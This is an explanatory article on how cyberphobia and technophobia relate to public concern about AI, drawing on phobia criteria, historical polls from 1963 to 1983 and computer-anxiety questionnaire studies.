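# Cyberphobia and public fear of AI: how general anxiety about computers relates to concern about advanced AI

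## What cyberphobia, technophobia and concern about AI mean

Cyberphobia, or computerphobia, is a fear of or aversion to computers strong enough to cause distress or avoidance. The words spread in the early 1980s, when computers were moving into homes, schools and offices and some people wanted to avoid them. Today many people are uneasy about artificial intelligence (AI), with worries ranging from job loss to human extinction. People disagree about whether this unease is the old fear of computers applied to AI or a response to particular dangers. The evidence comes from polls, clinics, questionnaires and experiments that often measured different things under similar names, so the terms need to be defined first.

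Cleveland Clinic's patient guide *Cyberphobia (Fear of Computers)* describes people with cyberphobia who stop going to work or school because there might be a computer there. Computer anxiety is a milder unease about using computers, which researchers measure by questionnaire. An office worker who dreads looking stupid at the keyboard but still does her work on the computer has computer anxiety.

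Technophobia is fear or avoidance of new technology, and people who use the word usually mean that the fear is irrational. In its guide to technophobia, Cleveland Clinic gives the example of people who avoid mobile phones, cash machines and credit cards. It also counts fear of AI as a form of technophobia, though that classification is disputed.

Researchers use "AI anxiety" to mean a score on a questionnaire about unease with AI. The score combines feelings about using AI with beliefs about what AI will do, so a high total could reflect nervousness about learning to use a chatbot or an expectation that AI will put people out of work. A specific concern is a belief that AI may cause a particular harm, such as job loss, hacking or loss of human control. A translator who happily uses AI every day but expects it to halve her income has a specific concern, and perhaps no anxiety about using the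 tool. The most serious specific concern is existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

Older descriptions of computerphobia did not distinguish feelings from beliefs. Nextgov's *Remember 'Computerphobia?'* (2015) quotes a list of symptoms from a 1996 book, *Women and Computers*, that includes both a fear of touching the computer and the feeling that "you can be replaced by a machine". The second is a prediction about employment, so evidence about employment, rather than treatment for anxiety, would show whether it is mistaken.

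### When a fear counts as a phobia

Psychiatrists diagnose extreme fear of a particular thing as specific phobia only if it meets strict criteria. *Impact of the DSM-IV to DSM-5 Changes on the National Survey* (2016), published by SAMHSA, the US government's mental health agency, lists the criteria from the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual (DSM-5). The object must almost always provoke immediate fear, and the person must actively avoid it or endure it with intense fear. The fear must be out of proportion to the actual danger, persist, typically for six months or more, and cause serious distress or impair the person's work, social life or other functioning. Another mental disorder must not explain the fear better.

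Ordinary wariness of computers falls well short of an anxiety disorder. In *Fear of Falling Behind and the Medicalization of Computer Attitudes*, the historian of technology Sanvitale (2019) found that many of the psychologists who studied computerphobia in the 1980s agreed that most of their participants did not qualify for such a disorder under the diagnostic manual of the time.

Neither cyberphobia nor technophobia is a separate diagnosis in DSM-5, but that doesn't rule out diagnosing them, because the manual gives criteria for phobias rather than a list of them. Cole (2024) makes this point in *Is trypophobia real?* to defend another unlisted fear, the aversion to clusters of small holes. Fear of cats is also unlisted, and nobody doubts that it exists. A person whose fear of computers met every criterion would be diagnosed with "specific phobia", presumably of the "other" type, which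 also includes children's fear of loud sounds and costumed characters. In this sense, Cleveland Clinic can call cyberphobia a type of specific phobia. Technophobia fits less easily because "technology" is hardly a specific object, though some clinicians treat it in the same way.

Proportion is the criterion that is hard to apply to fear of AI. The previous edition of the manual required patients to recognise that their fear was excessive. DSM-5 dropped that rule and instead requires that the fear exceed the actual danger, which someone other than the patient can judge. Under ICD-11, the World Health Organization's current manual, the fear must similarly be disproportionate to the actual risk in the conditions the person normally lives in, according to *Taxonomy of anxiety disorders*. The danger from a house spider is easy to judge, but the danger from advanced AI is disputed, so anyone who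 calls fear of it phobic is taking a side in that dispute.

### Where the words came from

Merriam-Webster dates the word *computerphobe* to 1974. Timothy Jay, a psychologist at a Massachusetts college, gave the first scholarly definition of computerphobia in 1981, writing for educators. He defined it as resistance to talking or even thinking about computers, fear or anxiety towards them, and hostile or aggressive thoughts about them.

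The "cyber" in "cyberphobia" comes from "cybernetics", which comes from the Greek word for a ship's helmsman. The word was in print by 1984, though some accounts date it to 1985. Hi-Res' *Perspectives* (1984), a news column in a home-computer magazine, quoted the chairman of computer science at Florida State University as saying that about 30 percent of adults suffered from cyberphobia, but gave no source for the figure. By then, according to Nextgov, computerphobia was appearing in newspapers, training manuals and advertisements, and it stayed in fashion until the 1990s.

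People gave names to fears of technology before computers existed. In *Resistance to New Technology*, the social psychologist Bauer (1995) describes "siderodromophobia", a nineteenth-century term for adverse reactions to railways, including fever after a journey and frenzy at the sight of a passing locomotive. Later, in the American debate over nuclear power, some writers diagnosed "nuclear phobia".

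These words carry a judgement. Dictionary.com defines *cyberphobia* as "an irrational or disproportionate fear", so anyone who accepts the label also accepts that their fear is unreasonable. Bauer objects to the practical effect as well as the wording, because if people resist a badly designed computer system and a psychologist diagnoses a phobia, the users get therapy and the system stays as it is. Charles Rubin, who wrote a cover story on computerphobia for *Personal Computing* in 1983, had already complained that anyone who wasn't keen to use a personal computer was now supposed to be sick.

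Sanvitale goes further and argues that the label served to discredit critics. Her best evidence comes from Jay's own article, which quoted the slogan "let's bend, fold and mutilate these cards!" as an example of aggressive feelings towards computers. The slogan came from the Free Speech Movement, the student protest that began at Berkeley in the 1960s, and referred to the punched cards on which institutions kept their records. The students were protesting against standardised education and a standardised society, but Jay treated their political grievance as a symptom. Sanvitale does not deny that clinical fear of computers existed, but her example shows that a definition that includes "hostile thoughts" can easily take in people who are not afraid.

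### Correlations, factors and samples

Whether concern about AI and technophobia are the same thing depends partly on how strongly they are correlated. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two measures are related across people. At 1 they rise together in a perfect straight line, at 0 they have no straight-line relation, and below 0 one tends to fall as the other rises. The square of the correlation is the shared variance, the share of the differences between people on one measure that the other accounts for statistically. A correlation of 0.5 therefore leaves three quarters of the differences unaccounted for. A correlation also does not show which of two things causes the other, or whether something else causes both.

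Dancker Daamen and Ivo van der Lans give a worked example in the volume that Bauer edited. Their interviewers asked 197 residents of the Dutch city of Leiden whether the advantages of new "technology in general" outweighed its disadvantages. They then asked about nine specific technologies and repeated the general question word for word at the end.

| Attitude to "technology in general", compared with attitude to: | Correlation at the start | Shared variance | Correlation at the end | Shared variance |
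|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer technologies | 0.21 | 4% | 0.36 | 13% |
| Nuclear power | 0.03 | under 1% | 0.36 | 13% |
| Average of the nine technologies | 0.16 | 3% | 0.51 | 26% |

At the start of the interview, people's general view of technology was only weakly related to their view of computers and almost unrelated to their view of nuclear power. The interview itself produced the much higher figures at the end. Daamen and van der Lans infer that few people have a settled opinion of technology in general, and that when asked for one, they form it from whatever examples are in mind. By the end, the interviewers had supplied nine. The study measured approval rather than fear, in a small sample from one city, but it is a reason to check question order whenever a survey reports a close link between attitudes to AI and attitudes to technology.

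A factor is a group of questionnaire answers that rise and fall together, which researchers take as a sign of one underlying attitude. If the people who feel nervous using AI also tend to expect it to cause mass unemployment, those answers form one factor. If the nervous users and the pessimists are mostly different people, the answers form two factors, and researchers can't tell the groups apart from a single total score.

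In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of being selected, so a pollster can estimate how common a worry is in a whole country and calculate the margin of error. A study of psychology students or online volunteers can still show whether two attitudes are correlated, but it cannot reliably show how many people hold either.

### Three explanations of concern about AI

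The general-fear hypothesis is that concern about AI mostly reflects a broader fear of technology or a fearful temperament. In the first version, people worry about AI because it is a new technology. In the second, they worry about it because they worry about most things.

One rival explanation is that dislike of technology increases concern about AI, but much of that concern comes from elsewhere, such as a person's job, reading or distrust of the companies involved. The other is that technophobia and concern about AI are largely separate, so a person's feelings about technology in general are a poor predictor of whether AI worries them.

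Taken literally, "mostly" means that more than half the variance is shared, which requires a correlation of about 0.7. There is no agreed line between "partly shared" and "largely separate", but a correlation of 0.3 is a reasonable one, because below it less than a tenth of the variance is shared. Imprecise questionnaires usually lower correlations, so a result of 0.6 would not rule out the general-fear hypothesis, but a result of 0.2 from decent questionnaires would be very hard to reconcile with it.

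Cyberphobia, technophobia and concern about AI are all explanations of why people worry. They don't show whether AI is dangerous, since a technophobe can be right about a particular machine.

### What the general-fear hypothesis predicts

If concern about AI works like a phobia, or like something similar but milder, five predictions follow. Some are stronger tests of the hypothesis than others.

**Worried people avoid the technology.** Avoidance is a central feature of phobias. StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work, gives the examples of drivers who take a longer route to miss a bridge and patients who refuse to see a doctor for fear of needles. If fear of AI is a phobia, people who have it should use AI less. Evidence against this would be heavy users who worry as much as non-users, or more. Low use among worried people would be weaker evidence for a phobia than it seems, because people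 also avoid AI on principle or have no need for it. The *Canadian clinical practice guidelines for the management of anxiety* similarly distinguish the active avoidance found in phobias from passive avoidance for other reasons.

**People who worry about AI should also have unrelated fears.** According to the Canadian guidelines, fewer than 10 percent of patients with a specific phobia have only one fear, and the average in one survey was three. By Sanvitale's account, a pre-existing anxiety disorder was also the only predictor of computerphobia on which researchers in the 1980s agreed. So people who worry about AI should also be unusually afraid of heights, spiders or illness. If they are not, or if their other fears are confined to related dangers such as surveillance and cyberattacks, that would count against the hypothesis. This mainly tests the fearful-temperament version, because a person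 could fear every new machine without being afraid of spiders.

The technophobia version predicts that older and less experienced people worry most about AI. Cleveland Clinic reports that clinicians believe cyberphobia is more likely in people over 65 who did not grow up with computers and may not understand them. The fearful-temperament version does not make this prediction, because specific phobias in general become less common with age, according to StatPearls. If young, technically skilled people worry as much as older people, that would be evidence against the technophobia version, but the fearful-temperament version could still be true even if the young worry more.

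If people fear the technology itself, the particular harm should matter little to them. Their ratings of job loss, hacking and human extinction should rise and fall together and form a single factor, and a person alarmed by AI in weapons should also be alarmed by AI in cancer screening. It would count against the hypothesis if answers split into several factors, or if the same people welcomed some uses and opposed others. Differences in average ratings alone would not count against it, because someone with a phobia of dogs may still fear a mastiff more than a terrier.

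**Experience and information reduce the fear.** The standard treatment for a specific phobia is gradual exposure to the feared object, so that the patient learns it is safe. Cleveland Clinic recommends this for cyberphobia, along with computer lessons, and Rubin told his nervous readers in 1983 to give the machine a chance to prove itself. If concern about AI is the same kind of fear, it should fall as people become familiar with AI. If people who use AI more or learn more about it stay as worried as before, or become more worried, that counts against the hypothesis. Testing this requires an experiment or a study that follows the same people over time, because people who like a technology are the first to adopt it, which skews any comparison of users with non-users. If concern does fall, researchers also need to check what people were told, because good news about a real danger should reassure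 people whose concern is reasonable as well as those with a phobia.

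## What polls found about computers and automation, 1963 to 1983

In May 1963, interviewers asked a cross-section of 3,000 Americans what they thought of computers, which few of them had ever seen. Robert S. Lee, a sociologist who studied public attitudes for the computer maker IBM, described the results in the trade magazine *Datamation* in 1966 and published a statistical analysis, "Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution", in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1970. Most people admired computers, but some were uneasy about them, including some of the admirers. Later surveys continued to find this mixture, and also found that people's opinions depended heavily on what a computer was used for.

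### Admiration and unease in the same person

Lee's respondents rated how far they agreed with a series of statements about computers. In *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage* (1986), Noble and O'Connor combined some of these statements with others from a newer study. Their list included "There's something exciting and fascinating about electronic brain machines" and "There is no limit to what these computers can do".

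The answers in Lee's survey formed two factors. The first was a view of the computer as a beneficial tool for business, science and the space programme, and the second was a view of it as an "awesome thinking machine" that works on its own and might outthink people. Unease about computers was associated with the second view.

Lee called the two views completely independent. Knowing how useful a person thought computers were gave almost no clue to whether that person found them unsettling. The correlation between admiration and unease was near zero, whereas it would have been close to −1 if they had been opposite ends of one scale. If half the public scores high on admiration and half on unease, and the two are unrelated, about a quarter scores high on both. Someone in that quarter might be delighted that computers will help put astronauts on the Moon and still dislike the idea of a machine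 that thinks.

The two factors may be slightly less independent than they appear. Some people agree with almost anything an interviewer reads out, so they score high on both, which can hide a tendency for people who admire computers to be less uneasy about them.

Lee also found that the main source of unease was the idea of a machine that could do what only human minds had done before, which made people feel less special. Unemployment could also have explained it, since the US rate stayed at 5 percent or more until the mid-1960s and some people blamed automation. The economist Martin Gainsbrugh replied to them in the same issue of *Datamation*. Lee regarded the idea of such a machine as a misconception, and for the machines of 1963 it was, but the unease still rested on a belief about what computers could do.

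Among college-educated people without technical training, those who came across data processing through work or friends were less uneasy about computers than those who did not. People who worked directly with computers showed almost no unease. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had also found little anxiety among about 60 users of a shared computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. These findings fit the idea that experience reduces fear, but people who disliked computers may simply have avoided them. Lee doubted that the pattern would hold once ordinary people encountered programs that could adapt and hold a conversation.

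In 1971 the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS) and *Time* magazine sponsored another national survey. *Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies* (Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson, 1987) reports that a little over half the sample thought computers were dehumanising people and making them too dependent, while a larger share thought computers would improve life. Since both groups were majorities, some people must have held both views. The magazine *Computer* reported what was apparently the same survey under the headline *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972). Most computer polls of the decade found a similar mix of optimism and concern.

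Elizabeth Zoltan and Alphonse Chapanis found similar factors when they surveyed accountants, lawyers, pharmacists and physicians in Baltimore in 1982. Noble and O'Connor report that the first factor closely resembled Lee's "beneficial tool" and the second concerned the computer as cold and dehumanising.

Morrison (1983), in *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, repeated Lee's study with students at an Australian university and suggested that attitudes might have worsened. The students were worried about lost jobs, dehumanisation and the control computers could have over their lives. These worries formed the factor that explained the most variance, whereas in Lee's study the "beneficial tool" factor had explained the most.

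That change reveals little about how worried people were on average, because a factor's share of the variance reflects how much people differ from one another. If every student had thought computers equally useful, usefulness would have explained no variance. Morrison was also comparing Australian students with a cross-section of American adults from twenty years earlier, so the students' concern, though real, does not establish a trend.

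In 1984, Noble and O'Connor surveyed users of a new computer catalogue in the same university's library. Their 271 respondents varied widely in how much they distrusted computers, yet 95.6 percent found the catalogue acceptable. The more distrustful users expected to use it somewhat less in future. Everyone answered at a catalogue terminal, so the survey missed anyone who avoided the terminals. Still, it shows that people can distrust computers in general and be content with a particular computer they use.

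### Computers were popular and data banks were not

The political scientists Todd La Porte and Daniel Metlay wanted to know whether the public was turning against technology, as many commentators believed in the early 1970s. For *They watch and wonder* (La Porte and Metlay, 1973), interviewers questioned a nearly random sample of 980 adults in California in the summer of 1972. In the spring of 1974, they interviewed 472 of the same people again and added 316 new ones. *Public attitudes toward present and future technologies* (La Porte and Metlay, 1974) compares the responses from the two years.

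The researchers first asked whether existing technologies had made life better or worse. In 1972, 64 percent of respondents said automated factories had made life better and 19 percent said worse. The figures were almost the same in 1974, when the questionnaire also covered computers. Of those asked, 73 percent said computers had made life better, 14 percent said worse and the rest were in between. That put computers about level with television and cars. The figures appear to come from the 316 new respondents, which would make the margin of error about five percentage points, too small to cast doubt on the large majority in favour.

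La Porte and Metlay then described twelve technologies that might come into wide use and asked people whether they supported each one. The table shows the average answers for six of them, on a scale from −3 (strong opposition) to +3 (strong support).

| Proposed technology | 1972 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| Urban rail | 1.83 | 1.60 |
| Nuclear power | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Cable television | 0.99 | 0.76 |
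| Drugs to control the behaviour of people with mental disorders | 0.30 | −0.23 |
| Genetic engineering of future generations | −0.70 | −1.08 |
| Computer data banks about the public | −0.79 | −1.38 |

Data banks came last of the twelve in both years, even though the interviewers described them favourably, as a way for government and business to get up-to-date facts for their decisions. The public thought computers had improved life but firmly opposed their use for data banks.

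Another question in 1974 suggests the reason. La Porte and Metlay listed ten social problems and asked whether more technology would help solve them. Large majorities thought it would help with public transport and the energy crisis. The privacy of personal records was the only problem that more people thought technology would make worse (42 percent) than help solve (32 percent).

La Porte and Metlay's regression analysis is a better test of the general-fear hypothesis than these average ratings. They estimated how strongly several attitudes predicted support for each technology, holding the other attitudes constant. For anti-missile defences, the weight was about 0.4 for being certain of the benefits and about −0.4 for being certain of the drawbacks, but only about 0.1 for a person's overall view of existing technologies. This overall view had some influence for most of the twelve technologies,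 but beliefs about the particular technology mattered much more. The analysis cannot show which came first, and some people may have become certain of the drawbacks because they already disliked the technology.

La Porte and Metlay also argued that these opinions were stable. Among the people they interviewed in both 1972 and 1974, about 61 percent on average gave a second answer within one step of their first. On a seven-point scale, two answers picked at random would be that close nearly 40 percent of the time, so individuals changed their minds more than La Porte and Metlay implied. The public's ranking of the technologies was much steadier.

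### Who disliked technology

Writers at the time often described opponents of technology as young, poor, uneducated and liberal. La Porte and Metlay tested this description and found it needed "substantial revision".

Opinions of technology varied with income and politics, but not significantly with age or education. In 1972, La Porte and Metlay combined answers about five existing technologies into one score. By this measure, 30 percent of people with incomes under $3,000 thought technology had made life worse, compared with 13 percent of those with incomes of $20,000 or more. So did 40 percent of strong liberals and 14 percent of strong conservatives. But one of the five technologies was the atomic bomb, so some of the liberals' dislike of technology may have been dislike of nuclear weapons.

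The stereotype was less accurate when people judged the twelve proposed technologies one at a time. La Porte and Metlay found that liberals were keener than conservatives on cable television and saw more drawbacks in anti-missile defences. Younger people also saw more advantages in cable television but were less keen on space travel. More educated people favoured solar power and space travel but were less keen on anti-missile defences. Each group supported some technologies and opposed others, which is hard to explain if one group is simply afraid of machines. The differences were mostly small but had grown since 1972, and La Porte and Metlay expected technology to become more of a political issue.

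They concluded that policymakers would be wrong to see the public as irrationally opposed to technology. In another paper from the same project, La Porte objected to calling uneasy people anti-rational, because the label doesn't explain why they are uneasy or show whether they are right.

The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers* reported a national Louis Harris poll from around 1980 in which 60 percent of Americans thought computers had improved the quality of life. Liberals, younger adults and college graduates were among the groups that rated computers most highly.

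The evidence on age is mixed. *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (Ahl, 1976) reports answers that the hobbyist magazine *Creative Computing* collected from 843 people in the United States and Germany during 1975. Young respondents were more sceptical, with 54 percent thinking computers would improve health care, compared with 79 percent of adults. The sample was informal, and about a third of respondents had training or experience in computing, so the results cannot be taken as public opinion in either country.

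Reese and colleagues found the opposite in a 1984 telephone survey of 1,076 Texans. Older people were more pessimistic about new communication technologies, including how many people could afford them and how much control they would give people over what they watched and read. The effect of age was modest, and on privacy it disappeared once the researchers controlled for education and income. The prediction that older people are the most worried therefore has some support, but far less than the stereotype of the elderly technophobe suggests.

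The Texan survey also found that opinions on different technology issues were mostly only weakly related. Reese and colleagues asked about five issues. The answers on affordability and on who would benefit had a correlation of 0.54, but no other pair had a correlation above 0.20, so each of the other pairs shared at most 4 percent of their variance. A strong general attitude to technology should have produced higher correlations, even with single, imprecise questions.

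### Jobs, privacy and thinking machines in Canada

The Canadian government commissioned the most detailed survey of the period because it was considering computer services for the home. The Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972) reports interviews with 1,030 people across Canada in June 1971. Only 13 percent said they had any direct contact with computers, but 72 percent received computer-printed items at home, most often bills.

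Few Canadians believed in the thinking machine that had troubled Lee's respondents. Asked to choose a description of computers, 60 percent chose "very efficient mathematical machines" and 16 percent chose "intelligent machine". Fewer than half of that 16 percent thought computers were more intelligent than the average person. Only 14 percent agreed that computers can think the way humans can. Even so, 53 percent agreed that there was almost no limit to what computers could do, and 35 percent thought computers could make some important decisions better than people.

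Canadians were more worried about the social effects. About 70 percent expected computers to cause unemployment, 62 percent felt that computers were turning individuals into numbers, and 55 percent thought people would think less. Only 28 percent thought computers would take over their personal lives, and 86 percent recognised the importance of computers in scientific research.

The expectation of unemployment was more common among blue-collar workers (74 percent) than among professionals and managers (60 percent), and more common among women (78 percent) than among men (62 percent). The difference between occupations is consistent with people partly judging the risk to their own kind of work, though it could also reflect education or familiarity with computers.

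The Social Survey Research Centre ran a factor analysis on 27 of the questions, and the results partly support both sides of the argument about general fear. The largest factor included expecting unemployment, feeling like a number, fearing for family life and fearing a loss of personal control. Lee had found that job loss was not central to people's unease, but in Canada expecting unemployment was correlated with the broader worries, as the general-fear hypothesis predicts.

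However, concern about privacy and belief in the benefits of computers each formed a separate factor. All seven factors together explained only 53 percent of the variance. People with the broadest worries tended to be outside the mainstream of employment and to expect computers to change their children's lives greatly, while those most worried about privacy were men in the cities of Ontario and British Columbia.

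The two kinds of worry were still connected, since expecting personal information to leak was the best single predictor of the broader worries. The Canadian results therefore best fit the middle explanation, in which general unease about computers accounts for part of people's concern and particular issues account for much of the rest.

### Why the percentages are hard to compare

Small differences in wording can affect these surveys' results more than several years of changing opinion, so differences between the results may not show a trend. The questions about jobs are an example. The wording of the 1975 statement comes from Creative Computing's questionnaire, and the result comes from its report of the answers.

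| Survey | What people judged | Pessimistic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1971 | Whether computers will cause unemployment | About 70% |
| California, 1974 | Whether more technology will help or hurt in providing jobs | 24% |
| *Creative Computing*, 1975 | Whether computers will create as many jobs as they eliminate | About 25% |

The two surveys used different statements, samples and countries, so the gap between their results does not show that the public became three times as optimistic in three or four years. Anyone who expects some job losses can agree with the Canadian statement, while the *Creative Computing* statement is about the balance between jobs lost and jobs created. A person can believe without contradiction that computers will put some people out of work and that they will create as many jobs as they destroy.

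Questions about privacy have the same problem even within a single survey. In Canada, 37 percent agreed that computers threatened their personal privacy, but 53 percent thought it likely that the wrong people would get hold of information stored on computers. In the Harris poll, slightly more than half of Americans saw computers as a threat to privacy, while 80 percent thought computers made it easier to obtain confidential information improperly. Either pair of figures could support a claim that the public was alarmed or that it was fairly calm.

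Ahl compared his results with the AFIPS/Time survey and reported that support for using computers to store and check credit records had fallen from 75 percent in 1971 to 64 percent in 1975. The questions were similar but not identical, and the second figure came from an informal sample in two countries, so support may not have fallen.

More basically, these polls are limited evidence about cyberphobia because they recorded opinions and rarely asked whether people felt distressed near a computer or went out of their way to avoid one. Someone who agreed that computers would cause unemployment might have been very worried about it or hardly worried at all. Lee's questions about unease came closest to measuring distress, but they did not measure how strong the feeling was or whether it disrupted anyone's life.

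Researchers sometimes counted predictions as fears. The Social Survey Research Centre listed the expectation that information would leak under "fears, anxieties or concerns", although a calm person could make that prediction. It also suggested that any programme to change the public's relationship with computers should perhaps be seen as a form of therapy. Yet in the same report it accepted that some of the fears might be well founded, and that such attitudes would probably not change.

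## Studies of people who feared computers, 1981 to 2013

The polls of the 1960s and 1970s recorded what people expected computers to do, but rarely whether computers distressed them. Psychologists and education researchers began studying that question in the early 1980s. By the end of the decade they had written almost 300 articles and dissertations on it, according to a count by Bauer that Sanvitale cites. The general-fear hypothesis depends on their results, which show how closely fear of computers was associated with other fears.

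### Measuring computer anxiety

Jay's 1981 definition of computerphobia combined resistance, fear and hostility, but did not specify how much of any of them made someone computerphobic. Other researchers wrote questionnaires to settle that. *Measuring the technophobia among middle-aged and older adults in Latvia* (Zarina, Circenis and Erts, 2018) reports that Jay's work became the rationale for more than 20 measures of computer attitudes, anxiety and aversion.

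Robert Heinssen, Carol Glass and Luanne Knight published the Computer Anxiety Rating Scale, one of the most popular measures of computer anxiety, in 1987. People rate a list of statements from 1 to 5, and a higher total means more anxiety. In *An Examination Of The Factor Structure Of The Computer Anxiety Rating Scale*, Havelka and Beasley used a modified version with 20 statements, so totals could range from 20 to 100. One statement is "I feel apprehensive about using computers". Others concern the person's ability ("I have difficulty in understanding how a computer works") or the machines ("I dislike working with machines that are smarter than I am").

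The 331 American business students in Havelka and Beasley's study scored 42 on average, and more than 90 percent of them scored below 60, the neutral point. They worried most about destroying a lot of information by hitting the wrong key, which was a real possibility.

In *Cognitive Factors in Computer Anxiety*, Glass and Knight (1988) tested whether computer anxiety scores predict how people react to an actual computer, in a study of 135 undergraduates. They randomly picked 30 students from the top third of scores and 30 from the bottom third, and all but one agreed to take part. About four weeks later, each student used an Apple II to do three tasks that required no knowledge of computers. Towards the end of the first task, the program displayed a planned error message and beeped loudly.

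The students rated their anxiety from 0 to 100 just after logging on and again after the beep. High scorers' ratings rose from 41 to 51, and low scorers' from 20 to 22. The high scorers also had more self-critical thoughts. They took about 18 minutes to finish, compared with 12 for the low scorers, though that difference was just short of statistically significant.

The scale had therefore identified people who were uneasy, but few of them behaved as if they had a phobia. On average they noticed about one of eight bodily signs of anxiety, such as sweating hands or a racing heart. The only student who declined to take part was a high scorer, but the other 29 came and used the computer. They were earning course credit, which may have overcome some reluctance.

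### How Rosen and Weil defined a technophobe

The psychologist Larry Rosen and the clinical psychologist Michelle Weil, who ran a federally funded programme to treat computerphobia in California, used a wider definition. Under it, a technophobe might be anxious about using computers, have negative attitudes to computers or their effect on society, or have self-critical thoughts while using one. They wrote a 20-item questionnaire for each of the three. Confusingly, they also called the anxiety questionnaire the Computer Anxiety Rating Scale, but in theirs people rate how nervous different situations would make them, from "not at all" to "very much".

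Rosen and Weil sorted scores into no technophobia, low technophobia and moderate or high technophobia. Zarina and colleagues give the low band on the anxiety questionnaire as 42 to 49, so the moderate or high band must start at 50. Someone who answers "a little" to half the items and "a fair amount" to the other half scores exactly 50. This is modest nervousness, far below the criteria for a specific phobia.

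Combining the questionnaires raised the numbers further. For *Technophobia Amongst Older Adults in Ireland*, Hogan gave the questionnaires to 160 members of retirement clubs in Galway and Clare. Among women over 65, 36 percent were in the top band for anxiety and 26 percent for negative thoughts, but 52 percent were in the top band overall. It seems that a high score on either questionnaire was usually enough to put someone in the top band overall.

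The attitudes questionnaire had a different problem, which was low consistency between its items. Researchers use Cronbach's alpha to check whether items measure the same thing. It is close to 1 when people answer them consistently and close to 0 when their answers are mostly unrelated. Hogan obtained 0.88 for anxiety but only 0.28 for attitudes, so she left out the attitudes data. Zarina and colleagues obtained 0.55 for attitudes from 62 Latvians, and Hogan notes that other studies outside the United States had the same difficulty. The Irish respondents apparently had no single attitude for or against computers, much as the Leiden residents had no settled view of technology in general.

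### Technophobes and uncomfortable users

Rosen explained his three types of technophobe in the Los Angeles Times' *When High Technology Equals High Anxiety* (1993) by imagining asking each to program a coffee maker. The anxious technophobe breaks into a cold sweat and his mind goes blank. The cognitive technophobe may look calm but keeps telling himself that he can't do it and that the dishes need washing. The uncomfortable user is slightly nervous and may have some negative thoughts about the role of digital coffee makers in society.

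These types do not specify how broad each person's fear was. Perhaps the most frightened people were uneasy about technology in general, while less frightened people were uneasy only about computers.

If that is so, and concern about AI works in the same way, the general-fear hypothesis could be right about a small, very frightened group and wrong about a much larger group with milder worries. A survey that pooled the two groups would show a moderate correlation between technophobia and concern about AI that described neither group well. Researchers would need to study the most fearful people separately.

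Mild unease about computers was far more common than serious fear in a 1984 survey of students and business people by Weinberg and Fuerst, which Glass and Knight cite. It classed 25 percent as mildly computerphobic and another 5 percent as more seriously affected. The combined 30 percent may be the origin of the figure that the Florida State computer scientist quoted that year. Weinberg and Fuerst's categories were not the same as Rosen and Weil's.

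Havelka and Beasley report that Rosen and Weil later ran a factor analysis of their anxiety questionnaire and found that unease about consumer technology formed a separate factor from unease about learning to use computers. People nervous about one were not reliably nervous about the other. This fits the idea that some people are uneasy only about computers, though it does not compare severe fear with mild unease.

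### Technophobia in 23 countries

Weil and Rosen's largest study, published in 1995, covered 3,392 first-year students at 38 universities in 23 countries. More than half the students had high levels of technophobia in eight countries, including Japan (58 percent), Mexico (53 percent), India, Poland and Kenya. Only the United States, Israel, Singapore, Hungary and Croatia had rates below 30 percent.

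Some accounts give 29 percent as the rate for the whole study, but this appears to be the American figure. The Los Angeles Times' *Widespread Consumer Fear of New Technology Found* gives about 30 percent for the American students. The average of the 23 national rates must also be above 29 percent, because eight were above 50 and ten more were at least 30.

According to the same article, all the Indonesian students were technophobic. In July 1993, Rosen put the Israeli rate at about 10 percent. The published paper dates the data collection to 1992–94, so the newspaper figures may be preliminary.

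Rosen pointed out that Israel and Singapore, which had the lowest rates, were both highly technological societies. That would fit the idea that familiarity reduces fear, but Japan was at least as technological and had one of the higher rates. The students were also not probability samples of their countries and averaged only about 150 per country.

The same score probably didn't mean the same thing everywhere. Rosen and Weil found that the anxiety items formed different factors in different countries, and the attitudes questionnaire was unreliable outside the United States. A rate of 100 percent in Indonesia may reflect how students there used the answer scale more than how frightened they were. The study is good evidence that people in many countries were uneasy about computers, but weak evidence about which countries were the most uneasy.

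### Experience, age, sex and other anxieties

In 1999, Chua, Chen and Wong pooled the results of earlier studies of computer anxiety in a meta-analysis. According to Hogan, they found that women at university were generally more anxious than men, though the strength of the relationship was inconclusive, and that people with more computer experience were less anxious. They also concluded that computer anxiety makes people avoid computers.

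*Computer anxiety* (Powell, 2013) reviewed 276 articles from the 1990s and 2000s. Of the 80 that examined sex differences, 40 found women more anxious, 35 found no difference and five found men more anxious. About two thirds of the studies of college students found no difference. Of the 40 articles that examined age, 16 found older people more anxious and 16 found no relationship. These counts don't measure how large the differences were, and the studies ranged from 12 to 2,456 participants.

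The test statistics in two of the individual studies can be converted into approximate correlations. Havelka and Beasley's figures come from the part of their questionnaire about general anxiety over using computers.

| Higher computer anxiety went with | Study | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety about mathematics | Glass and Knight | 0.42 | 18% |
| Less interest in mechanical things | Glass and Knight | 0.35 | 12% |
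| A generally anxious temperament | Glass and Knight | 0.27 | 7% |
| Less computer experience | Glass and Knight | 0.26 | 7% |
| Under five years of computer use | Havelka and Beasley | 0.26 | 7% |
| Being a woman | Havelka and Beasley | 0.19 | 3% |

Glass and Knight's figures are probably too high, because they compared only the top and bottom thirds of students. Even so, anxious temperament shared only about 7 percent of its variance with computer anxiety. Rosen and Maguire's 1990 meta-analysis, *Myths and Realities of Computerphobia*, similarly found that computerphobics tended to have other anxieties, but that these accounted for little of the variance. Researchers agreed, as Sanvitale reports, that anxious people were more likely to fear computers, but the link was small, which is evidence against the fearful-temperament version of the general-fear hypothesis, at least for computers.

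The link with mechanical interest gives the technophobia version slightly more support, though a person can lack interest in machines without fearing them. The strongest link was with mathematics, perhaps because many people in the 1980s thought of computing as a kind of maths.

Havelka and Beasley's more experienced students were less anxious about using computers and more confident that they could learn, but they were no less worried about the power of computers. The questionnaire covered that worry with two statements, the one about smarter machines and another about becoming dependent on computers and losing the ability to reason. An earlier study by Chu and Spires found much the same. Two statements are a limited measure, and Havelka and Beasley suggest that they may not measure anxiety about using computers at all.

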